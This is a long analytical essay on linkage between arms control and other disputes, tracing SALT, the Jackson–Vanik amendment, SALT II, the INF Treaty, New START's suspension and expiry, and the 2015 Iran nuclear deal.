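North Vietnam launched a large offensive in March 1972. Kissinger flew secretly to Moscow in April, and Nixon sent him several messages telling him not to discuss other business if the talks on Vietnam proved unsatisfactory. The talks were unsatisfactory, but Kissinger discussed SALT anyway. He came back with Soviet acceptance of a five-year freeze on offensive missiles and a proposal to limit submarine-launched ones. Nixon was angry but accepted the results.

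By then Nixon needed the arms agreement for his own purposes. In a message preserved in State Department records, Kissinger explained that he had arranged to leave one SALT issue unresolved so that Nixon could settle it in person at the summit and get "double credit", for the breakthrough and for the signing. These plans made it hard for Nixon to threaten to do without an agreement.

On May 8 Nixon announced that the United States was mining Haiphong, North Vietnam's main port, and resuming heavy bombing. Rogers had warned that this "would sink the summit", as Nixon recalls in a conversation reproduced in the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Kissinger also expected Moscow to cancel and suggested that Washington cancel first to avoid the humiliation. Treasury Secretary John Connally persuaded them not to.

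Nixon arrived in Moscow on May 22. Four days later he and Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty, which limited defences against missiles, and an Interim Agreement, which froze the number of missile launchers for five years. Writing at the time in *Mr Nixon's Mission to Moscow*, Jain found it remarkable that the visit was taking place at all. In 1960 Nikita Khrushchev had broken up a summit over a single American spy plane.

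The Soviet Union had a very good excuse to walk away but didn't, which is some evidence that it wanted the arms limits. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet official who worked on the preparations and later defected, wrote that the leadership never seriously considered cancelling. By his account, a new generation of military leaders hoped that SALT would reduce spending and give them a "breathing space" to narrow the technological gap.

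The CIA's *Kremlin Politics* (1972), written while Nixon was in Moscow, describes a less confident government. It infers that the Soviet leaders were undecided after May 8 and probably had a showdown around May 15, and that Petro Shelest, the most outspoken critic of Brezhnev's policy of better relations with the West, was then demoted. It also judges that Brezhnev had staked even more prestige on treaties with West Germany, which the parliament in Bonn passed on May 17. A quarrel with Washington that week might have endangered them. Moscow had other reasons to go ahead with the summit, including trade, China, and a joint declaration of principles that it regarded as American recognition of its equality. The arms limits were part of a package that the Soviet leaders valued more than a gesture of solidarity with Hanoi, but we can't tell from this episode what they would have risked for the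 limits alone.

Nixon was willing to lose the arms agreement to avoid defeat in Vietnam, but not to hold it back until Moscow delivered a settlement. He signed while the war was still going on, despite what Kissinger had told Dobrynin in 1969. Soviet help afterwards was modest. According to a State Department record from shortly after the summit, Nikolai Podgorny, the Soviet head of state, was waiting for Hanoi's reply to an offer to come and explain the discussions.

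### Jackson–Vanik puts a price on trade

Kissinger had left trade until last because he saw most economic dealings as favours to the Soviets. In October 1972 the two governments signed a trade agreement. The United States would apply its normal tariffs to Soviet goods, and the Soviets would repay part of their debt from the Second World War. But Congress had to approve the normal tariffs, and many members had a demand of their own.

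That summer the Soviet Union had imposed a "diploma tax" on educated people emigrating, as Jewish Virtual Library's *Jews In Former Soviet Union* explains. The tax fell heavily on Jews hoping to leave for Israel. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik responded with an amendment to a trade bill. It covers countries with "nonmarket" economies that deny their citizens the right to emigrate or charge them more than a nominal sum to do so. Under the U.S. Code's *Freedom of emigration in East-West trade*, such a country cannot receive normal tariffs or American government credits, and the president cannot conclude a commercial agreement with it. The president can waive these penalties a year at a time after receiving assurances about the country's future emigration practices.

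The United States had suspended normal tariffs for nearly all communist countries in 1951, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Jackson-Vanik Amendment*. The amendment therefore took away nothing that the Soviet Union already had. But Moscow had negotiated for those tariffs in 1972, and Congress was now demanding a further concession in return for them.

The threat of the law seemed to influence Moscow, which stopped collecting the diploma tax in 1973 while Congress was still considering the amendment. In October 1974 Kissinger, by then secretary of state, wrote to Jackson describing private Soviet assurances about emigration. Jackson made the exchange public and named 60,000 visas a year as a benchmark. The Soviet foreign minister protested that Moscow had promised no such thing. The Senate Finance Committee discussed the issue with Kissinger in December at its hearing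 *Emigration Amendment to the Trade Reform Act of 1974* (1974). President Gerald Ford signed the law on January 3, 1975.

Within two weeks Moscow refused to bring the trade agreement into force, and it later stopped its debt payments. Jackson–Vanik may not have been the only reason. Congress had also capped American government loans to the Soviet Union at $300 million over four years, which made the reward for freer emigration much smaller just as the demand became public.

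| Year | Jewish emigrants from the Soviet Union (approximate) | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 13,000 | Before the diploma tax |
| 1973 | 35,000 | Amendment before Congress |
| 1974 | 21,000 | Bargaining over its terms |
| 1975 | 13,000 | Law in force, trade agreement rejected |
| 1979 | 51,000 | SALT II signed |
| 1986 | 1,000 | Soviet war in Afghanistan |
| 1989 | 71,000 | Gorbachev's reforms |

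These figures do not clearly show whether the law worked. Emigration fell by more than a third in 1974, before Ford signed the law, and then fell again. It rose to a new peak in 1979 and almost stopped in the 1980s, although the law hardly changed. Emigration followed the general state of US–Soviet relations much more closely than it followed the law. A defender could reply that the law gave Moscow a reason to let people leave whenever it hoped for better relations, as in 1979, when some in Washington were discussing a waiver.

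Romania's case shows that the same law could work. Romania received a waiver in 1975, which gave it normal tariffs. In 1982 it announced an education tax on emigrants, much like the Soviet one. The Reagan administration said it would end normal tariff treatment, and Romania dropped the tax. Romania already depended on these tariffs, so the United States could threaten a real loss. As a small country, Romania could also back down with less damage to its standing than a superpower could.

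Nixon and Kissinger had opposed the amendment, even though they constantly used linkage themselves. *Entangling Alliances* (Musgrave, 2010) offers an explanation, concluding that the most important benefit of a president's autonomy may be the ability to refuse linkage. Nixon tied the return of Okinawa to limits on Japanese textile exports, but resisted pressure to use American security ties the same way against Taiwan's textiles. Jackson–Vanik took away this ability to refuse, since a president could waive the law but not repeal it.

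The law long outlasted the emigration restrictions it was meant to end. The first President Bush began waiving it for the Soviet Union in December 1990, Moscow adopted a freer emigration law in 1991, and the Soviet Union dissolved that December. President Clinton found Russia in full compliance in 1994, but Congress did not remove Russia from the law until December 2012, and then only in an act that also imposed sanctions over human rights. In the meantime, some members used the law for other purposes, including as leverage in a dispute over American poultry exports. The Wilson Center's *U.S.-Russian Relations* (2010) describes a conference that year at which the Russian human rights campaigner Ludmila Alexeeva praised the law as evidence that profit alone did not drive American lawmakers. That is a fair defence of the law as a statement of principle, but it was seriously flawed as a bargain,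 because Russia met the condition and then waited two decades for permanent relief.

### SALT II from the Horn of Africa to Afghanistan

Ford and Brezhnev agreed on the outline of a second arms treaty at Vladivostok in November 1974, but their governments argued for years over Soviet bombers and American cruise missiles. Jimmy Carter inherited the negotiations in 1977. By the end of that year the Soviet Union was airlifting weapons to Ethiopia, where Cuban troops were helping to drive back a Somali invasion.

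Carter's advisers disagreed about whether this should affect SALT. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, said publicly in March 1978 that Soviet conduct in the Horn of Africa would complicate the talks. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, wanted to keep the two apart because he thought a treaty was valuable whatever happened in Ethiopia. Carter said his government was not initiating any linkage, but that Soviet actions would make a treaty harder to ratify. He was treating linkage as a fact about American voters and senators that a president could not change.

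Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on June 18, 1979. It would have limited each side to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 by the end of 1981. Ratification needed two-thirds of the Senate, and 19 senators signed a letter expressing serious concerns, according to the State Department. That summer the discovery of a Soviet brigade in Cuba delayed the treaty further, although the troops had probably been there for years. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved it in November by nine to six.

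The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. In early January 1980, Carter asked the Senate to delay considering the SALT II treaty, and the Senate never voted on it.

Even so, the limits largely held. Carter said the United States would respect them as long as the Soviet Union did. Reagan had called the treaty "fatally flawed" as a candidate, but adopted much the same policy in 1982. In 1985 he ordered a missile submarine dismantled so that a new one would not put the United States over a ceiling. American officials accused Moscow of violations, including testing a forbidden type of missile and encrypting test data. In May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would no longer base decisions about its forces on SALT, and in November it exceeded a limit by equipping another bomber with cruise missiles. Moscow said it would keep to the limits for the time being.

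### Why the treaty failed and the limits lasted

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended any hope that the Senate would approve SALT II, though the treaty might have failed anyway. The timing suggests that linkage kept it from taking legal force, since the invasion changed neither the treaty's text nor the missile counts, and Carter still thought the treaty served American interests. But many senators already objected to the terms themselves, especially the Soviet advantage in very large missiles. Others doubted that the United States could verify compliance after the Iranian revolution closed American listening posts near Soviet test ranges. Shortly before the invasion, the Senate Armed Services Committee adopted a report against the treaty by ten votes to none, with seven members abstaining.

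Because SALT II was never ratified, the Soviet Union never made the reductions the treaty would have required. It had about 2,500 launchers and bombers in 1979 and would have had to eliminate some 250 of them. Most of the ceilings that both sides observed in practice required them to stop adding weapons or to retire old ones as new ones arrived. The lack of ratification also made it easier for Reagan to abandon the limits in 1986, because he had no treaty in force to withdraw from. Legal force might not have helped for long, however, since SALT II would have expired at the end of 1985 unless the two sides extended it.

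The years after 1980 are better evidence that both governments wanted the limits for their own sake. The United States had restricted grain sales to the Soviet Union and led a boycott of the Moscow Olympics, so generous trade terms could not have been what sustained the arms limits. In repeated-game terms, the limits seem to have been sustainable without linkage to trade. The United States benefited because SALT II capped the largest Soviet missiles at ten warheads each, although they could have carried many more, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had called the treaty a modest but useful step. The Soviet Union benefited because the treaty restricted American cruise missiles. Satellites let each side count most of the other's silos and submarines, so neither had to rely on trust. Both governments had also continued to observe the earlier Interim Agreement after it expired in 1977.

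The limits survived a very bad period in relations, but keeping to them required fairly little sacrifice. The ceilings were high, and the United States crossed one soon after that ceiling began to interfere with a weapons programme that Reagan wanted. Congress and the European allies also pressed him to keep to the limits, which gave him a political reason to do so apart from their military value.

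Defenders of linkage can accept most of this and still say that Carter and Vance were mistaken to hope that an arms treaty could be kept separate from other Soviet conduct. Nixon had argued in 1969 that confrontation in one place and cooperation in another could not coexist for long. After the invasion of Afghanistan, senators had to decide whether to trust the Soviet government to keep a treaty, and they could reasonably treat its conduct as evidence. On this view, a president does not protect arms control by ignoring Soviet behaviour, because the Senate will make the link later, when he can no longer use it to win Soviet concessions.

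This argument is strong for ratification, which needs broad public support. It is much weaker for the policy of 1969, when Nixon tried to trade arms talks for Soviet help in Vietnam, though he wanted the talks himself. It also doesn't explain why two hostile governments kept to an unratified treaty. The Senate approved the INF Treaty on shorter-range missiles in May 1988, days after Soviet troops began to leave Afghanistan, which fits the defenders' case. But the SALT limits had already lasted through more than six years of the war there.

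## The INF Treaty and New START: one agreement freed from a package, one drawn into a war

In 1971 Kissinger persuaded Moscow to limit offensive missiles and the defences against them at the same time. Fifteen years later the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, refused to limit one without the other. He dropped that condition within five months, which led to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. New START, a 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, did not depend on any such package, but the war in Ukraine disrupted it.

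### The package at Reykjavik

Gorbachev and Reagan met in Reykjavik, Iceland, on October 11 and 12, 1986. American officials expected modest progress towards an agreement on the number of missile warheads. According to documents in *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006), Gorbachev went much further, proposing to halve both sides' long-range weapons, remove all intermediate-range missiles from Europe, and promise not to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years. Reagan wanted to eliminate all ballistic missiles over ten years, but he also wanted to continue testing for the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), his programme to develop missile defences, some of them based in space.

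The Soviet side had a military reason for tying missile cuts to limits on SDI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American shield could stop 2,000 warheads. If the Soviet Union fired 10,000, then 8,000 would get through. If it had cut its arsenal to 5,000, only 3,000 would. Halving the arsenal would reduce the number of warheads that got through by more than 60%, so the Soviet Union had good reason to ask about the shield before agreeing to the cut. When Nixon linked arms control to Vietnam, the two issues had no such connection.

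Reagan saw the SDI missile shield as insurance against a madman who obtained nuclear missiles after everyone else had destroyed theirs, and compared it to keeping gas masks after a ban on chemical weapons. Gorbachev feared that the United States would use it to put weapons in space and perhaps to strike first. The disagreement was partly about cheating. Neither country would gain much by hiding a few missiles if both had shields, but a country with the only shield could hide missiles and also be safe from retaliation. Reagan therefore offered to share the technology, but Gorbachev did not believe him, since the United States would not even share milking machines. Georgy Arbatov, a Soviet adviser, told the American negotiators that their plan required "an exceptional level of trust".

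The talks failed over whether the United States would confine its SDI testing to the laboratory. Klein's account of the summit quotes Reagan's diary: "The price was high but I wouldn't sell." SDI could have been a very valuable bargaining chip, and Reagan's refusal to trade it was strong evidence that he did not see it as one.

The two sides had come much closer on intermediate-range missiles. As Savranskaya and Blanton explain in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, the Soviets agreed to leave British and French weapons out of the count and accepted the idea of cutting or even eliminating their own missiles in Asia. SDI, which was meant to shield the United States, would hardly have affected intermediate-range missiles, because the Soviet ones threatened Western Europe and the American ones threatened the Soviet Union from Western Europe. The link to SDI was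 mainly a source of leverage, but it also served a purpose in Moscow, where the Ministry of Defence had accepted the deal on intermediate-range missiles only as part of the package.

### Gorbachev unties the package

The Soviet position on SDI softened quickly. On October 30 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, discussed allowing tests in the air and on the ground, but not in space. By then the Iran–Contra scandal was about to engulf the Reagan administration, which was retreating from the summit's larger ideas.

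American visitors told Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, that the package made further progress impossible and that each issue needed separate talks, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2019). On February 25, 1987, Alexander Yakovlev sent Gorbachev, whom he advised, a memorandum about a visit by prominent Americans, including Kissinger and Vance. Yakovlev argued that Gorbachev had to sign a separate agreement on intermediate-range missiles soon if he hoped to conclude a larger treaty on long-range weapons before Reagan left office. The Politburo agreed the next day, and Gorbachev announced the decision on February 28. That evening a Soviet negotiator told his American counterpart, Paul Nitze, that Moscow still wanted to move quickly on long-range and space weapons, according to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the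 Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva*. Nitze called the move constructive.

Untying the package left a dispute over the SS-23, or Oka, a new Soviet missile that the United States wanted the treaty to cover. Its tested range was 400 km, below the treaty's planned lower limit of 500 km, so Soviet commanders had a good case for keeping it. In April, Gorbachev agreed to give it up at a meeting with the American secretary of state, to which Akhromeyev was invited only after the decision. The defence minister, Sergey Sokolov, called the concession a "state crime". He lost his job in May, after a West German amateur pilot flew through Soviet airspace and landed in central Moscow. Without the package, the military no longer had the limits on SDI that had made the deal acceptable to it, and Gorbachev had to overrule its objections.

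Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in Washington on December 8, 1987. It banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American.

Verification went much further than under SALT, which had relied mainly on satellites. Inspectors checked each side's declared stocks, watched missiles being destroyed and could visit declared sites at short notice. They also kept a permanent watch outside one former missile factory in each country. Gorbachev told The Moscow Times (2012) that he had insisted on strict reciprocity, so if Americans monitored a Soviet plant, Soviet inspectors would monitor one in Utah. A joint commission resolved disputes, and he did not remember any that needed his or Reagan's personal attention.

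The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden cruise missile.

### Why he gave way

Gorbachev's aide Anatoly Chernyaev wrote in his diary in January 1986 that the country had to be freed from the burden of the arms race before it could revive. Economic pressure helps explain why Gorbachev wanted arms agreements. It does less to explain why he separated the INF Treaty from the package, because the Soviet economy was under much the same strain at Reykjavik, where he kept the package together. Intermediate-range missiles were also a small part of the military burden, and the Oka was expensive to destroy.

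A changed view of SDI explains more. Soviet scientists such as Evgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev doubted that it would work, and Gorbachev's advisers knew that decoys and extra warheads could defeat a shield cheaply. If SDI was less dangerous than Gorbachev had feared, he gave up less by dropping the demand for limits on it. But he had told the Politburo to "stop being afraid of SDI" in March 1986, seven months before he let the Reykjavik talks fail over it. He may have needed time to persuade others, or still have hoped that Reagan would concede something for a deal.

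Western firmness worked only after the Soviet Union had a leader who badly wanted an agreement. NATO's deployment of Pershing II missiles in 1983 gave Moscow something to bargain for, but the Soviet Union first responded by walking out of the talks. Dobrynin, the ambassador who had dealt with Kissinger, later wrote that Reagan's belligerence had produced the opposite of what Washington intended. Gorbachev called the missiles "a gun pressed to our temple". Under him, the Soviet Union made significant changes to meet American demands, beginning with freeing the agreement from the package, as a National Security Archive text republished by History News Network describes. The final treaty closely resembled Reagan's "zero option" of 1981 and went beyond it.

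The package was useless to Gorbachev because the Americans would not accept the link, and his changed view of SDI made it acceptable to abandon. Neither fully explains why he abandoned it when he did. According to Savranskaya and Blanton, Yakovlev's argument about the American political calendar persuaded him. He gave up the link because he thought a quick agreement on one issue would help him get a larger one on another.

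That hope was disappointed, as Reagan left office in January 1989 without signing a treaty on long-range weapons, and the two countries did not sign START I, the first treaty to cut them, until July 1991. Separating the issues made an agreement possible where the package had produced none, which fits Sebenius's point that removing an issue can restore a zone of possible agreement. But Moscow separated them by making a unilateral concession on the issue it had cared about most.

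### New START's limits and inspections

The old link with missile defence survived in a weaker form. When the Soviet Union signed START I, it declared that an American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty would be a reason to leave. After the United States withdrew in 2002, Russia abandoned START II, a later treaty that had never entered into force, but stayed in START I. It had also already negotiated a new agreement with Washington. A government that threatens to link two issues may later decide that it prefers to keep the agreement.

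Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START, which replaced START I, in April 2010, and it took effect on February 5, 2011. Its preamble acknowledged that offensive and defensive weapons were related, but the treaty did not restrict existing or planned American defences. It also did not make compliance depend on how either country behaved elsewhere, and even its withdrawal clause referred to events related to the treaty's subject.

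From 2018 each country could have no more than 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, including those not deployed. Each bomber counted as one warhead toward the warhead limit, although it could carry 16 to 20, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains. For missiles, the treaty counted the actual warheads on board.

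To check those numbers, each country gave the other a list of how many warheads each of its missiles carried. Inspectors could then visit a base at short notice, choose one missile and count the warheads on it. The hosts could cover the warheads to protect secrets, as long as inspectors could still count them. Each side could make ten visits a year to bases with deployed weapons and eight to places that held only non-deployed ones.

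The two countries also exchanged information on the location and status of their weapons. Each missile had a unique identifier, and Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left its factory at Votkinsk, so that American satellites could follow it. The two countries shared recordings from up to five missile tests a year, and a joint commission handled questions about the treaty.

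This system let each side check the other's declarations in several ways. An inspector who found four warheads on a missile declared to carry three would have evidence of a false declaration, and a missile that satellites spotted at an undeclared site might also indicate one. The two governments extended the treaty by five years in February 2021, a year before Russia invaded Ukraine.

### Inspections stop and the limits remain

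Inspections first stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic, when both governments agreed to pause them, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American arms control organisation. That pause was unrelated to Ukraine. The United States tried to restart inspections in 2022, but Russia refused. In August Russia formally closed its sites to inspection, saying that Western sanctions and travel restrictions prevented its inspectors from working in the United States on equal terms.

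The US State Department reported in January 2023 that Russia was violating New START by refusing inspections and meetings of the joint commission. On February 21, Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024), a comparison of international security agreements, identifies Western support for Ukraine as the main reason he gave. Putin also complained of Ukrainian drone attacks on bases for Russia's long-range bombers. He said Western specialists had helped with the attacks, and he treated the idea of letting Americans inspect such bases as absurd.

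The United States called the suspension "irresponsible and unlawful". In June it stopped sending Russia most of the treaty's notifications and all its missile-test data, and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. Washington called these lawful countermeasures meant to bring Russia back into compliance. They were not linkage, because the United States was responding to a breach on the same issue. Russia's suspension was close to enforcement linkage, because Russia withdrew cooperation on nuclear weapons in response to American policy on Ukraine. It did not fully qualify because that policy had broken no agreement with Russia.

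Both governments nevertheless said they would keep to the numerical limits.

| Date | Inspections and data | Numerical limits |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Both sides pause inspections because of Covid-19 | In force |
| August 2022 | Russia closes its sites to inspectors | In force |
| February 2023 | Russia suspends participation and stops treaty data exchanges | Both sides say they will keep to them |
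| June 2023 | United States withholds most notifications and test data, and revokes visas | Both sides say they will keep to them |
| February 2026 | Treaty expires | No legal limits; Russia promises restraint if the United States does the same |

The pandemic helped determine this order, because Russia only had to refuse to restart inspections that had already stopped. But verification is also likely to fail first because it depends on visas, flights and regular contact between officials, all of which a political crisis disrupts. A government can also stop it overnight, lose almost nothing by doing so, and start it again if relations improve. Exceeding the limits would have required Russia to prepare and load more warheads, and might have led the United States to do the same. Suspending inspections let Putin show anger while keeping the part of the treaty that restrained American forces.

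The loss of inspections still mattered because satellites, which had been enough to check most of the SALT limits, could not show how many warheads a missile carried. Without inspectors, New START's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads was much harder to check. In its report on compliance in 2024, the State Department judged that Russia might have exceeded the limit by a small number during parts of the year, but could not establish whether it had.

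The repeated game described earlier shows why such uncertainty can weaken a limit. In one example, a government stood to gain 10 by cheating and to lose future benefits worth 12, so it complied. Suppose that without inspectors the other side takes two years longer to discover a breach. The losses then begin two years later and are worth only 12 × 0.8², or about 7.7, so the government does better by cheating even though the limit and its benefits are the same. A limit on compute would face the same problem if monitoring stopped and secret training runs took longer to discover.

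Washington alone could not keep New START separate from the war in Ukraine. It wanted inspections and talks to continue, but Russia still rejected talks in 2024 because of American support for Ukraine. Russia's suspension of the treaty did not end that support. The Soviet Union had signed the 1972 arms agreements despite the American bombing of North Vietnam, but in 2023 Russia was fighting the war itself, and it already had most of what it could expect from the treaty until 2026. Putin also had much less trade and goodwill to lose than Brezhnev had.

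### After the treaty expired

New START allowed only one extension, so keeping legal limits after February 5, 2026 would have required a new agreement. On September 22, 2025, Putin proposed that both countries informally observe the main limits for another year. President Donald Trump called this a "good idea", but the United States never formally replied, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026).

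Russia's earlier linkage cannot explain that silence on its own. Trump called New START "badly negotiated" and said it was being "grossly violated", according to The Kyiv Independent. The lack of inspections had made the charge of violations harder to answer. American officials also objected to the treaty's omissions and wanted a new agreement to cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and address China's growing arsenal. China refused to join disarmament negotiations at that stage, arguing that the United States and Russia should first reduce their much larger forces. Trying to include China might eventually produce a better treaty, but it made a quick replacement for New START much less likely.

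As the treaty expired, American and Russian representatives reportedly discussed observing the limits for six more months. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* noted that neither president had approved the idea and that it was unclear from reports whether it included verification. On February 11 the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would keep to the limits only as long as the United States did. He thought Washington was in no hurry to exceed them. A few days earlier, an American official had said that the United States could draw on its undeployed nuclear weapons if the president ordered it.

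Missile defence became an issue again in May, when Xi Jinping and Putin condemned Trump's plan for a "Golden Dome" shield, according to The Kathmandu Post's *Xi and Putin unite in criticism of US* (2026). Russia also continued to link nuclear talks to wider relations after the treaty ended. In June its deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, said there was no full dialogue on nuclear stability and that resuming it would depend partly on a change in American policy towards Russia, as Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Рябков* (2026) reports.

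Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they gave no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Their declaration also left out Ukraine, although Trump and Putin had both raised it in the meeting. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, points out that even the 1987 summit statement named Afghanistan, where Soviet troops were then fighting. Reagan and Gorbachev had discussed that war openly and signed the INF Treaty without waiting for it to end. RIA Novosti's *Рябков оценил возможность возобновления диалога по ядерным вооружениям* (2026) reports that Ryabkov said the day after the Shenzhen meeting that there were no grounds to expect formal talks on nuclear weapons, either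 with the United States alone or with China as well.

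## The Iran nuclear agreement: a deal deliberately limited to one issue

Gorbachev had to separate the INF Treaty from other issues before he could sign it, whereas the governments that negotiated with Iran about its nuclear programme kept most other disputes out of the agreement from the start. On July 14, 2015, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China concluded a deal with Iran that restricted its nuclear work but not its support for armed groups abroad or its treatment of its own citizens. The deal barely addressed Iran's missiles. The United States withdrew less than three years later, partly because of these omissions.

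### Nuclear limits in return for trade

Centrifuges enrich uranium by raising its share of the isotope uranium-235. Fuel for power reactors typically contains less than 5% uranium-235, while weapons use uranium with about 90%. Reaching 20% takes about nine-tenths of the effort needed to reach weapons grade, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran Nuclear Agreement and U.S. Exit*, so a cap at a low level is much stricter than it may look.

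The text of the deal, E3/EU+3 and Iran's *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), sets these main limits (E3/EU+3 is a diplomatic name for the six powers and the European Union):

| Subject | Limit or measure | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | 3.67% | 15 years |
| Stockpile of enriched uranium | 300 kg | 15 years |
| Centrifuges at Natanz, the main plant | 5,060 of the oldest type | 10 years |
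| Fordow, an underground plant | No enrichment | 15 years |
| Centrifuge parts | Monitoring by inspectors | 20 years |
| Uranium ore concentrate | Monitoring by inspectors | 25 years |

Before the deal, Iran needed two to three months to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The deal's limits lengthened that to about a year. By January 2016 Iran had eliminated 98% of its enriched uranium and removed more than 13,000 centrifuges, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. After the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, confirmed that Iran had done what the deal required, the United States and the EU lifted nuclear-related sanctions on oil, banking and shipping, and the Security Council ended its earlier sanctions resolutions.

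The deal used enforcement linkage, since Iran would lose trade if it broke the nuclear limits. A government with a complaint first had to enter talks lasting up to 35 days. It could then notify the Security Council, which had 30 days to pass a resolution continuing sanctions relief. If any permanent member vetoed that resolution, the old UN sanctions would return. Permanent members can usually veto sanctions, but under this "snapback" procedure Russia and China could not use the veto to protect Iran. Iran, in turn, declared that it would treat renewed sanctions as grounds to stop keeping its commitments.

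### Why the negotiators left other disputes out

President Barack Obama defended the deal's narrow scope the day after it was reached, in the White House's *Press Conference by the President* (2015). He said other countries had joined the sanctions, some giving up billions of dollars in trade, because they agreed that an Iranian bomb would be a problem for everybody. They agreed on little else. Russia, for example, supported the same Syrian government as Iran and was unlikely to keep up sanctions to change Iran's policy there. Obama also argued that every other dispute with Iran would be more dangerous if it had a bomb.

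He gave a different reason for not making the deal depend on the release of Americans held in Iran. If Iran thought the two were connected, it might demand more concessions for the prisoners, and the United States would find it harder to walk away from a bad nuclear deal. Iran released most of the prisoners on the day sanctions relief began, after negotiations that the Congressional Research Service's *Iran Nuclear Agreement* (2016) calls "separate but parallel". The timing suggests that the two sets of talks influenced each other, but a dispute over prisoners would not have breached the nuclear limits.

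Missiles were harder to separate from the nuclear issue, because they could carry a nuclear warhead. The Security Council had also restricted Iran's missiles and arms trade as part of its nuclear sanctions, so Iran could argue that these restrictions should end with the others. The negotiators kept the arms embargo for five years and a weaker missile restriction for eight, but put both in a UN resolution rather than in the deal. The United States also kept its own sanctions over terrorism, missiles and human rights. It could add to them without breaking the deal, because its promise there covered only nuclear-related sanctions.

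### The money and the vote in Congress

The main objection to the narrow scope was that Iran could spend its new income on activities the deal did not cover. At the press conference, Obama acknowledged that Iran's military and allies would probably get some of the roughly $100 billion at issue. But he thought other countries would stop enforcing sanctions if the United States rejected the deal, and that Iran might then get $60 billion or $70 billion anyway. By that estimate, the deal gave Iran an extra $30–40 billion.

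Donald Trump later said that Iran's military budget had grown by almost 40% since the deal. That figure does not show how much of the increase came from sanctions relief, and Iran had supported Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, while under sanctions. However, the deal's supporters could not prove that the money went elsewhere, because even if Iran spent every dollar of relief on roads, it could move its existing road budget to the military.

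In September 2015 the House of Representatives voted 269 to 162 against a bill to approve the deal. Opponents in the Senate could not force a vote on a resolution against it, so the deal went ahead without Congress approving or disapproving it. Some members objected to the deal's scope, but others objected to its expiry dates, to any enrichment in Iran or to Obama himself, and the vote does not show how many held each objection.

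### Trump withdraws

The Trump administration certified in July 2017 that Iran was complying. In October Trump refused to recertify the deal, and in January 2018 he threatened to leave unless European governments agreed to fix it. His negotiator, Brian Hook, described the aim in Iran Watch's *Briefing on the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action Joint Commission* as a supplemental agreement with the Europeans. The agreement would impose new sanctions if Iran tested long-range missiles, obstructed inspectors or moved towards a weapon.

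Two American officials said in Israel Hayom's *Fate of Iran deal may rest on late European interventions* (2018) that by April the two sides were "close to an agreement" on missiles and inspections but "not there yet" on the expiry dates. Talks on Iran's regional activities had ended inconclusively. French President Emmanuel Macron proposed keeping the deal and adding agreements on missiles, regional security and Iran's nuclear work after 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *Europe Works to Save the JCPOA*.

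Trump announced the withdrawal on May 8, 2018. In the Trump administration's *Remarks on the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2018), he criticized the deal's own terms because its limits expired and its inspectors had no unqualified right to enter military sites. He also objected to Iran's missiles, its activities in Syria and Yemen, and its use of the money, none of which the deal covered. As proof of Iran's bad faith, he cited documents on its past weapons research that Israel had just published. The IAEA had already concluded in 2015 that Iran ran a coordinated programme of this research before the end of 2003.

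UN News' *Iran deal represents 'significant verification gain'* (2018) points out that Trump did not accuse Iran of violating the deal when he announced the US withdrawal. The IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, confirmed the next day that Iran was implementing its commitments (*Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano Following President Trump's Announcement*, 2018). Iran had twice exceeded its allowance of heavy water, which some reactors use, but had corrected this by exporting the excess. According to a passage quoted in FAS's *The Aftermath of US Withdrawal from the Iran Agreement*, Trump could have used the deal's own procedures to stop implementing it, but he reimposed sanctions instead.

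### Iran departs in steps

Iran kept to the nuclear limits for another year, hoping that the remaining parties could preserve its trade. Wasil and colleagues write that it began reducing its compliance as American sanctions intensified. In May 2019, days after the United States ended the last exemptions for buyers of Iranian oil, Iran announced that it would stop observing some limits. It exceeded the caps on stockpile and enrichment level in July, resumed enrichment at Fordow in November, and abandoned the limit on centrifuges in January 2020. In 2021 it began enriching to 20% and then to 60%, and it ended the additional inspections the deal had introduced.

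Iran broke the deal's limits first, while inspectors were still there to report it. It wanted Europe and the United States to see each step, because a secret breach would have put no pressure on them to restore its trade. Under New START, by contrast, Russia stopped inspections but said it would keep to the limits.

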